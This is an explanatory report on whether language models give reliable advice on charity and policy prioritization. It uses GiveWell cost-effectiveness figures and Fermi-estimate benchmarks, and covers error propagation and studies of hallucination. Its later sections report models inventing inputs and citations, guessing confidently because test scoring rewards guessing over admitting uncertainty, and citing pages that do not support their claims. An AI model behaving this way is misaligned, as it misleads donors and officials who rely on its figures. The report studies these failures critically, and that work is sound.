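# Reliability of language models as advisers on charitable and policy prioritization

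## How a cost-effectiveness estimate is built, and where a language model enters

Charitable and policy prioritization is the practice of comparing how much good different programmes do with a given sum, to decide which to fund. A health ministry does this when it chooses between vaccines and clinics, and a donor does it, usually with less calculation, when choosing between charities. The comparison rests on a rough calculation of how many people the money reaches and how much it benefits each of them. Donors and officials now also ask language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which programmes to fund. A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write an answer, which may include such a calculation or only its conclusion.

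Using AI is already common among policymakers. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and background research was the most common use, at 42% (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). In Britain, ministers, advisers and officials at HM Treasury have an internal tool built on Claude and ChatGPT (HM Treasury, 2026). Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

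Donors were further behind at the end of 2025. The charity monitor Give.org surveyed more than 1,500 US adults that December for its *2026 Donor Trust Report*. Among those who look for information before giving, 7% named AI summaries as an influence, while 54% named the charity's own website. The share naming AI summaries was 12% among the youngest adults and zero among those over 80. *How will AI tools affect online giving?* (Uchida, 2025) similarly reports that 4.5% of 1,728 donors used AI to find and research causes. None of these surveys separates requests for background from requests to rank programmes, so they don't show how many people take a model's ranking as advice.

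### From a Fermi estimate to a cost per death averted

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer reached by splitting an unknown quantity into parts, guessing each part and combining the guesses. The aim, as defined on the discussion site LessWrong, is to be right within about a factor of ten. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested language models on questions of this type from a school science competition. One question is how many feet of wrapping it would take to label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool, if each can is two inches in radius and six inches tall. The pool holds about 2,500 cubic metres and each can about 1.2 litres, so roughly two million cans fill it. The label around each can is about a foot long, so the labels take about two million feet of wrapping. The competition's key gives a million, which is the same power of ten.

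A cost-effectiveness estimate states how much good an analyst expects a programme to do for a given amount of money, for example in dollars per death averted. The example below uses invented round numbers.

A donor has $1 million and is considering a programme that hands out bed nets treated with insecticide, which protect children from malaria. Protecting one child for a year costs $5, so the money covers 200,000 children. Malaria kills 5 in every 1,000 such children a year, so 1,000 of them would die without nets. The nets reduce those deaths by 20%, which averts 200 deaths at $5,000 each:

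deaths averted = ($1,000,000 ÷ $5) × 0.005 × 0.20 = 200

cost per death averted = $5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.20) = $5,000

The cost per death averted does not depend on the size of the budget, but it varies in direct or inverse proportion to each of the other inputs. If malaria kills 2.5 children per 1,000 instead of 5, averting a death costs $10,000 instead of $5,000. If the cost, the death rate and the reduction are each wrong by a factor of two in the unfavourable direction, it costs $40,000.

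The donor's alternative is a livelihood programme that, for the same $1 million, doubles income for 10,000 person-years, such as 10,000 people for one year or 2,000 people for five. This assumption is generous. *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates that $10,000 in plain cash transfers directly doubles consumption for about 15 people for a year. That is 1,500 person-years per $1 million, less than a sixth of the imagined programme's effect. The article also estimates that $10,000 prevents two child deaths from malaria, which matches the example's $5,000 per death prevented.

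### Which inputs are measured, guessed or chosen

A real calculation has more steps. In December 2024 GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant for nets in four African countries, and GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* explains the reasoning with a simplified calculation for Nigeria. The table shows that calculation beside the illustrative example. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so GiveWell thinks the true value is as likely to be inside the range as outside it.

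| Input | Illustrative example | GiveWell, Nigeria | Range | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $5 | $20.20 | $15.15–$25.25 | Mostly measured |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 0% | 22% | 14–30% | Guessed, with help from surveys |
| Years of protection | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8–1.5 | Partly measured |
| Malaria deaths per 1,000 children a year | 5 | 6.8 | 3.4–10.2 | Modelled from incomplete data, then adjusted by judgement |
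| Reduction in those deaths | 20% | 55% | 44–66% | Measured in studies, then adjusted |
| Loss because other funders might have paid | 0% | 15% | 3–26% | Guessed after interviews |
| Value of averting a young child's death, in person-years of doubled consumption | left open | 116 | none given | Moral choice |

GiveWell's figures yield about 170 deaths averted among children under five per $1 million, or roughly $5,875 per death averted before further adjustments. That is close to the $5,000 in the example, although hardly any of the inputs match. A year of added protection costs GiveWell's programme about $22 per child, more than four times the $5 assumed above, but the nets' effect is nearly three times as large and the death rate is somewhat higher, so the differences almost cancel. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are right, which matters when checking a language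 model's answer against a published figure.

The inputs also differ in how much they affect the result. A sensitivity analysis shows this by recalculating the estimate with one input changed at a time. GiveWell's best guess is 15 times the value of cash transfers. Varying the death rate across its range gives results from 7 to 22 times, while varying the share of children who would have had nets anyway gives only 14 to 16. GiveWell combines several sources for the death rate, including the Global Burden of Disease study and United Nations figures, and admits that it does not deeply understand why they disagree.

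Some inputs will remain guesses no matter how much research a funder pays for. For example, no trial can show what another funder would have done. GiveWell acknowledges in *How we work, #3* that its analyses "necessarily involve subjective judgments" and that experts might reasonably disagree with the results.

### Moral weights and the discount rate

Two hundred deaths averted and 10,000 person-years of doubled income have no common unit until someone assigns moral weights, which are the values they give to one kind of outcome relative to another. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year. On that scale, averting a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

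In early 2019, GiveWell based these weights mainly on its staff's personal values and gave averting a child's death a weight of 48. It then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who placed more value on averting deaths, especially those of young children, than the staff had. GiveWell raised the weight to 100 and used a 2020 survey of about 70 large donors to vary it by age. It calls the result unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale.

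The change in weights reverses the ranking in the example. At the 2019 weight of 48, the nets produce 9,600 units of value, slightly less than the livelihood programme's 10,000. At the current weight of 127, they produce 25,400. Both calculations use the same facts about nets, malaria and incomes. The two programmes would be equally good at a weight of 50. Governments also have to choose how to weigh health against income. GiveWell notes that they often use a "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying.

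Timing needs a decision as well. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst counts future costs and benefits for less than present ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its full value. An internal note by GiveWell (2020) recommended 4% for gains in consumption and built the figure from parts:

- 1.7 points because people expect to be richer later, so that extra money will help them less
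- 1.4 points for the chance that some upheaval wipes out the benefit
- 0.9 points for side benefits, such as better nutrition, that compound over time
- nothing for pure time preference, the view that welfare matters less merely because it comes later

Income growth is an empirical forecast, the zero at the end is a moral position, and the chance of upheaval is a guess. One of the two researchers who worked on the note preferred 6%.

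Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* later recommended keeping the zero and raising the growth component to 2.0 points. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that outside evaluators of that review also supported the zero but disagreed over how to discount health benefits. GiveWell's 2020 note does not discount deaths averted.

Suppose the livelihood programme in the example delivers its 10,000 person-years evenly, 1,000 at the end of each of ten years. Their present value is about 8,100 at a 4% discount rate and 7,400 at 6%. The choice of rate matters here, but far less than the choice between a moral weight of 48 and one of 127.

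### What one more donation adds

A programme's average effect is everything it achieves divided by everything it spends. A donor needs to know the marginal effect, which is what happens because of this donation that would not have happened otherwise. For Nigeria, GiveWell estimates that 22% of children would have slept under a net anyway, and it reduces the remaining benefit by 15% because another funder might have paid. Applying both adjustments to the example reduces the deaths averted from 200 to about 133 and raises the cost per death averted from $5,000 to about $7,500.

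A grant's marginal effect can also be a different kind of thing from what the money directly buys. GiveWell's grant pays for nets in four Nigerian states, but GiveWell expected those states to get nets eventually even without the grant. Its best guess was that the grant would shorten the interval between net campaigns across ten states from about 48–55 months to 40.

Other people's giving also changes the cost-effectiveness estimate. In July 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, and both organisations have since lowered their funding thresholds, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A lower threshold admits grants that do less good per dollar, so an estimate from before the gift may overstate what the next donation achieves. A model trained on the older estimate cannot correct it without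 searching for newer pages.

### Intervals, coverage and calibration

An adviser who is unsure of a number can give a range instead, such as "between 2.5 and 10 malaria deaths per 1,000 children a year". If the adviser thinks the range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, it is called a 90% interval.

Ranges for the inputs combine into a range for the result. Suppose the cost, the death rate and the reduction in the example each have a 90% interval running from half the best guess to double it, and their errors are independent. If all three were off by a factor of two and pushed the result the same way, it would be off by a factor of eight, but this rarely happens. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 2^√3, or about 3.3, so the 90% interval around $5,000 runs from about $1,500 to $16,600 per death averted. This partial cancelling is also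 why Fermi estimates work as well as they do, but it fails when one mistaken belief pushes several inputs the same way.

Testing an adviser's reliability takes many questions with known answers, because even a perfect adviser's 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and calibration is how closely the adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If 90 out of 100 of its 90% intervals contain the true value, the adviser is well calibrated; if only 70 do, it is overconfident. Width also matters, because a range from one dollar to a billion dollars per death is nearly always correct but useless. Epstein and colleagues therefore scored models on both coverage and width. Charity questions are hard to test this way because nobody knows, for example, the true malaria death rate in a particular Nigerian state.

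### How a language model arrives at an answer

In *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, an October 2026 article, Dunckelman and Pfeifer imagine a newcomer to charity who types "Where should I donate to save children's lives?" A search engine would once have returned a long list of links, but a chat service returns a written answer, which its model can produce in several ways, often combined. The model can recall a figure from its training text, usually without a firm link to the page or year it came from. It can reason in writing, using intermediate steps to work out later ones. With web search, software fetches pages and adds their text to what the model reads. The model can also write and run a short program, for example one that draws thousands of values for each input and reports the spread of results. The program handles the arithmetic but doesn't improve the inputs. *Answer engine optimisation*,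 a January 2026 test of chatbots, found that the Against Malaria Foundation reliably appeared in answers about the best charities, and attributed this to GiveWell's presence in both the training data and the pages the chatbots cited.

Errors can enter at each stage. The structure may be wrong. Nets cost GiveWell's grantee less than $5 each to buy and deliver, but getting one more child under five to sleep under a net costs $17 to $21, and an estimate that uses the first figure in place of the second will make the programme look about four times too good. An input may be invented, such as a death rate attributed to a survey that nobody carried out. Anchoring may pull the estimate towards a number in the question, such as a donor's remark that they have heard a life costs $500 to save. The range may be too narrow, for example a few hundred dollars either side of $5,000 when the inputs justify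 a margin of many thousands. And the language model may recommend the nets over the livelihood programme without mentioning any moral weight, so the donor accepts a value for a child's life without having seen it.

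## Fermi estimates: how models break a question down and how close they come

To make a Fermi estimate, a language model must choose how to split the quantity into parts, estimate each part, combine the estimates and check the units of the result. The method helps when the parts are easier to guess than the whole. In *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, a set of class notes, Sempere (2022) claims only that multiplying the steps together can "sometimes" beat guessing the quantity directly. How often this is true for a language model depends on which steps it gets wrong.

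### An error at each step

A model can break a question down in a way that makes no sense and still get close to the right answer. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced REALFP, a set of 928 Fermi questions collected from websites, quizzes and science olympiads. The researchers trained T5, a language model of that time, to answer them with short calculations. One question was how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. The reference solution multiplies 1.27 million people airborne worldwide by 6.7%, Europe's share of the Earth, and gets about 85,000. T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000, which scored 0.98 out of 1. Comparing only the final numbers would not have revealed the error. Such errors are harder to notice in charity estimates. A bed net calculation that doesn't account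 for children who would have had a net anyway is missing a step, but its total still looks plausible.

A model can break a question down correctly and still get the wrong answer because it uses a wrong value. Sentinel (2026), which is building a new set of Fermi questions for testing models, asked a model what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worldwide concrete production would fill. The model divided the mass of concrete by its density and then by the canyon's volume, which it put within about 10% of the official figure. But it recalled annual concrete production as 4 to 5 billion tonnes. That is close to the figure for cement, which is only one ingredient of concrete, so the answer was about six times too low. The model also checked its production figure by adding up guesses for China and the rest of the world, but it got a similar total, apparently because those guesses also fit cement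 better than concrete.

Combining the values takes arithmetic, which was still a weak point for models in late 2025. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave 500 everyday calculations to five models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models got 45–63% right. About a third of the errors were calculation mistakes, and another third were rounding errors, which hardly matter in a Fermi estimate. A model that can run a program avoids most of these errors. The researchers work for a company that makes online calculators.

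However, correct multiplication doesn't make up for wrong inputs. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had a group of small models list their factors and used software to multiply them. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Their explanation is that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuition.

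Unit errors are often large because they tend to be whole powers of ten. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a small Mistral model got about 30% of its unit conversions wrong, even after the researchers allowed for formatting problems. Of those 301 errors, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. A model would make this kind of error if, for example, it calculated in millimetres and then labelled the result as metres.

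Larger models seem to handle units better. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted wrong unit conversions into models' reasoning. GPT-4o mini went on to use the wrong value, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a large Mistral model were mostly unaffected. Herambourg and colleagues also found almost no unit errors in the five models they tested.

Conversions can still fail when a model passes its figures to other software. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from graphs in physics papers and a registry converts them. One paper plotted the square of the quantity that the registry needed. Sometimes the model and the registry both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake turned correct readings into errors of about eight orders of magnitude, until the researchers let only the registry convert.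 A similar mistake could occur in the earlier bed net example. If a model converts 5 deaths per 1,000 children to 0.005 and a spreadsheet divides by 1,000 again, the calculated cost per death averted rises from $5,000 to $5 million.

### Scores on the REALFP questions

Kalyan and colleagues score an answer by its distance from the reference answer in orders of magnitude:

score = max(0, 1 − |log10(estimate ÷ truth)| ÷ 3)

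An exact answer scores 1. An answer loses a third of a point for each factor of ten it is off by, down to 0 for a factor of 1,000 or more. If the true cost per death averted is $5,000, an estimate of $10,000 scores 0.90, one of $50,000 scores 0.67 and one of $500,000 scores 0.33.

The scoring rule is based on how science olympiads are marked, and it is lenient for a donor's purposes. In the earlier example, with a moral weight of 127 for a child's death, an estimate that puts the cost of the nets at 2.6 times the true figure still scores 0.86, even though it ranks the nets below the livelihood programme.

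In 2021 language models did very poorly on these questions. T5 scored 0.21 on average, even after training on similar questions. Answering "1,000" to every question scored 0.22, and a regression model that predicted a number directly from a question's wording scored 0.32. Breaking a question down helped T5 only when it was given the relevant facts. With them, it scored 0.18 when it answered directly and 0.36 when software carried out the calculation it had written. Without them, its direct answers scored 0.21 and its calculations 0.03.

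Four years later, *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on the same questions and reported scores from 0.40 to 0.50. The study also used GPT-3.5 to separate clear questions from those with vague or unusual terms. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the clear questions and 0.35 on the rest. A donor can apply this by asking what it costs to get one more child to sleep under a net for a year, which is clearer than asking what nets cost.

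Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports the most recent figures. In May 2026, an unnamed frontier model answered 557 questions without having been trained on them. Its median score was 0.737, which corresponds to an answer about six times too high or too low, so half of its answers were at least that close. Its mean score was lower, at 0.606, because some answers were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

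| Size of the correct answer | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 |

The number of steps made almost no difference to scores. Questions whose reference solution has five or more steps scored 0.602 on average, and those with at most two scored 0.608. The size of the answer mattered much more. Models scored lowest on fractions below one, the range that cost-effectiveness estimates rely on most. Yearly risks of death and treatment effects are nearly always in this range, such as the 0.005 and 0.20 in the bed net example. A single answer would have to be off by a factor of about 67 to score 0.391.

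Sentinel does not explain the low scores for small quantities, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found a pattern that may be related. All 15 of their small models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. If a model also overestimates a death rate or a treatment effect, the programme will look better than it is.

However, 53 questions are a small sample, and they may be a poor guide to charity questions. A model can often recall a published malaria death rate but has to work out most quiz answers. Kalyan and colleagues also acknowledge that REALFP leaves out questions about probability and risk and focuses heavily on the United States. REALFP is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would estimate a Nigerian child's risk of dying from malaria, and even weaker evidence of how well it would estimate how much a programme would reduce that risk.

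### When the reference answer is wrong

Some of the shortfall does not come from model errors. Sentinel warns that some of REALFP's reference answers are wrong and has found cases where the model was right, including a physics question whose reference solution uses the wrong formula. In other cases, the question has several defensible answers, or the model's answer differs from the reference only in format or unit.

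The published solutions contain doubtful assumptions too. One estimates the number of people airborne over Europe from Europe's share of the world's land, as if aircraft were spread evenly over every continent. Another multiplies recent yearly cigarette sales by 157 years to get about 10^15 cigarettes ever smoked. People bought far fewer cigarettes in the nineteenth century, but a model that allowed for this would lose points.

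Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for bad reference answers by picking out questions where their models agreed with one another but differed from the reference by a factor of at least 30. They found 29 such questions out of 529. Four had a value that could be checked elsewhere, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

Even if Sentinel's model scored zero on all 29 and deserved full marks, correcting them would raise its mean by only about 0.05, to 0.66. But this check finds only large errors, and it relies on agreement between models, which can also come from a shared mistake. Smaller errors in the reference answers could explain more of the gap.

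### OpenEstimate: guesses worth about five observations

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided doubtful reference answers in *OpenEstimate* by computing them from data. They calculated averages for randomly chosen subgroups in a US health survey, job listings from Glassdoor and company finances from PitchBook. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Hardly anyone will have published such a figure, so a model has to estimate it from related facts. The test contains 178 statistics: 74 on health, 61 on company finance and 43 on jobs.

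The models had to answer with a probability distribution, which gives a best guess and shows how far off it might be. The researchers compared each best guess with the average of five real records drawn at random from the subgroup. Most models were no more accurate on average than this baseline, and some were much worse.

The next table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than the records did, both on its own and when the researchers combined its guess with those records.

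| Dataset | Model beats 5 records | Model beats 30 records | Model plus 5 records beats the 5 alone | Model plus 30 records beats the 30 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Jobs | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |

Five records give a better estimate of some quantities than of others. The weights of five adults give a fair idea of the average weight, but the funding of five start-ups is a poor guide to average funding because a few firms raise far more than the rest. This is probably why even 30 records did not beat the model more often in finance.

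The last two columns matter most to a funder because they suggest using a model's guess to supplement a small survey. The standard way to combine the two is Bayes' rule, which weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation. Suppose a model's estimate of the malaria death rate is 5 per 1,000 and a small survey's is 8, each with a standard deviation of 2. The combined estimate is 6.5. If the model's stated standard deviation is instead 0.5, the survey has little effect and the combined estimate is 5.2.

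Stated confidence should track accuracy, but in OpenEstimate it did so only in some domains. Answers with less stated uncertainty tended to be more accurate on health, but not reliably so on finance or jobs. The models were overconfident about health and finance and underconfident about jobs. Their estimates also tended to be too high. Changing the prompt, the sampling settings or the amount of reasoning made no important difference.

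Units caused errors here too. The researchers dropped Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of their six models, from the main analysis because it misread units and its errors were orders of magnitude larger than the others'. In the prompt, they warned the models about one such mistake. One of the permitted formats requires the natural logarithm of the typical value, so a model estimating $30 has to enter about 3.4. If it enters 30, the estimate becomes about $10 trillion.

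These results are already old. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2024 or 2025, and none could search the web. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), a follow-up focused on reasoning effort and calibration, found that larger models do better but that extra reasoning does not always help.

### How errors in the inputs combine

Multiplying and dividing inputs becomes adding and subtracting when one takes logarithms:

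log(cost per death averted) = log(cost per child) − log(death rate) − log(reduction in deaths)

An error in any input therefore shifts the logarithm of the result by the same amount, up or down. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and it is their variances, or average squared errors, that add up. For three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ either way, the result is uncertain by a factor *F*, where

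log *F* = √[(log *f*₁)² + (log *f*₂)² + (log *f*₃)²]

The earlier range around the nets' $5,000 comes from combining three factors of 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Each factor is 0.301 on that scale, so together they give √(3 × 0.301²) = 0.521, and 10^0.521 is about 3.3. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that all the factors describe the same kind of range, such as a 90% interval.

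Because the formula squares each term, the most uncertain input dominates the uncertainty in the result. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 10 and two others by a factor of 1.5, the result is uncertain by a factor of 10.7. Measuring the other two perfectly would only reduce this to 10, so a donor should ask about the most uncertain input first.

The formula also shows when splitting a question makes the estimate worse. Three parts that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 are better than a direct guess that is uncertain by a factor of 10. But if each part is uncertain by a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of 54, so the direct guess is better. T5's calculations without supplied facts failed in much the same way.

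Errors with a common cause cancel less. If the errors in *n* equally uncertain inputs push the result in the same direction with a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes

log *F* = log *f* × √[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*]

When a model multiplies three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 2, the result is uncertain by a factor of 3.3 if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, 5.5 if it is 0.5 and 8 if it is 1. Charity estimates are prone to correlated errors. If a model takes all of its figures from a charity's own publicity, the cost is likely to be too low and the effect too high, and both errors make the programme look more cost-effective than it is.

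A consistent bias compounds instead of cancelling. Multiplying ten inputs that are each 20% too favourable makes the result too favourable by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. Ten independent errors of 20% in either direction would typically put it off by a factor of only about 1.8. A longer and more careful-looking calculation can therefore be less accurate than a short one if all its inputs share the same optimistic bias.

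### Why asking again helps so little

A user might hope to remove a model's errors by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. If the answers were unbiased and independent, the average of 30 would typically be between five and six times as accurate as one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with about 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They divided the error of each answer, measured in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

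error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + a random remainder

Averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces only the part of the error that varies between attempts. In the median model, error shared by all its answers to a question made up 90.6% of the variance. For example, a model that uses the cement figure for concrete will probably do so in most of its attempts. At 90.6%, a standard formula makes 30 answers equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased.

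Letting copies of a model discuss each other's answers did not help much either. After two rounds of revision, the spread among five copies' answers had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared was practically unchanged. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using each alone, but no mixture did significantly better than the most accurate single model.

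Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) had found in *Probing LLM World Models* that the median of repeated guesses was consistently more accurate than a single answer on tasks such as guessing how many marbles fit in a cup. Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated the test on 15 questions about objects in containers. The shared part of the error was smaller on these questions, at 76%, and repetition cut one model's error by 22%, but the median model's by only 2%. Repetition helps most when a model's answers scatter on both sides of the truth, as they may for an unfamiliar jar, and least when the model keeps recalling the same wrong figure.

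Fortuna and Bertalanič tested none of today's leading models and switched off extended reasoning, so the 1.7% doesn't measure how those models perform. Their main prompts also asked for the answer before the reasoning, which left the models little chance to work through the parts before giving a number. They suggest longer reasoning and looking up a value for each factor as remedies, but tested neither.

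## Invented figures and misread evidence

Looking up a value for each part of a calculation helps only if the value is real and the model reports it correctly. A language model with no figure for an input can still invent a plausible one, often worded like a figure that appears on thousands of web pages.

### Why a model produces a figure when it has none

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented facts to the way developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. It rarely misspells words, because spelling follows rules that recur throughout that text. Birthdays follow no rule, so if someone's birthday appears in the text only once, or never, the model has almost no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, though it has learned how to write a sentence about a birthday. The researchers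 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their mathematical argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true and false statements and uses the model to sort them, by checking whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. Then, approximately,

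share of false statements among those the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If a model tells true birthdays from false ones no better than a coin toss, it misclassifies half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false. A simpler rule for facts without a pattern is that the error rate after this stage should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

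Many inputs to a charity estimate, like most people's birthdays, appear in very few documents. Nigeria's national malaria death rate is on many pages, but a small charity's spending per child reached in one district may appear only in a single annual report. If language models are more prone to invent facts that are rare in their training data, a model is more likely to invent an input for an obscure programme than for bed nets.

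A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Later training ought to teach it to do so, but most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main tests. They doubt that adding a few special tests for invented facts would be enough.

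Models also tend to guess when a question leaves out a detail they need. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of five openly available models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the name of the person or thing it was about. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The models stated what they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

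A donor who types "What does it cost to avert a death with bed nets?" without naming a country is asking an incomplete question of this kind. Any single figure given in reply depends on an assumed death rate, and the reply's tone does little to reveal that assumption. About three quarters of the wrong answers in the study contained no hedge such as "might" or "I think". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning, but answers without one were still wrong 40.2% of the time. The researchers asked for concise answers and turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, which may have discouraged both hedges and clarifying questions.

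### Four faults that need different checks

People use "hallucination" for several faults that a reader would discover in different ways. The examples in this table are invented, except GiveWell's weights.

| Fault | Example | What a reader finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A death rate from "a 2024 household survey" | No such survey |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | "Nets halve child deaths", with a link to a trial that counted malaria infections | A working link and the right topic, but no figure for deaths |
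| The figure is outdated | "GiveWell gives averting a child's death a weight of 48" | A page from 2019; the current weight for ages one to four is 127 |
| The effect has no calculation behind it | "Insecticide resistance could reduce cost-effectiveness by 20%" | No input that changes, and no sum that produces 20% |

Models cite nonexistent sources most often when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated. That average includes small models and some from 2023, but the share was still 35.3% for the five models released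 in 2026.

Even the references to real papers often had errors. The journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of cases. When it was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the others. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identification number of an orthodontics paper. A reader who checked only that the number led to a real paper would have missed the error.

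Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that often did what Kalai and colleagues recommend, declining 52.1% of the requests and saying it could not supply reliable details. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. The test was harsh because models had to give a complete reference from memory, and 50 of the 69 passages had originally been published with a fabricated reference. But a reference counted as real if the paper existed, whether or not it supported the passage, so the results do not measure how often the references were relevant.

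Web search gives a model real pages to cite, but models still invent some web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 50,000 addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed, and 3% to 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The addresses with no archived copy probably never existed, although the archive also lacks some real pages.

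A research agent from Google, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's research agent was 3.5%, and most of its failed links led to pages that had once been real. These systems date from 2024 and 2025. In a second test, with newer models, health and medicine was among the worst fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 17.4% of the time in that field, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

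Broken links are also the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests each address, and the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. Another 10–20% remained unclassified, mostly because websites block automated visitors. A much smaller model used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

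A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions, retrieved the pages they cited, and had another model judge whether each page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39–77% of the cited claims were supported.

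Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 76.8%, while its successor Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, below GPT-5.2 at 58.8%. A donor therefore can't assume that a newer model's citations are sound.

More searching made support worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make:

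| Maximum tool calls | Claims with support, GPT-5.4 | Claims with support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model confuses facts from different pages when it has too many to combine. The experiment does not rule out that longer research also leads to more ambitious claims, which are harder to support.

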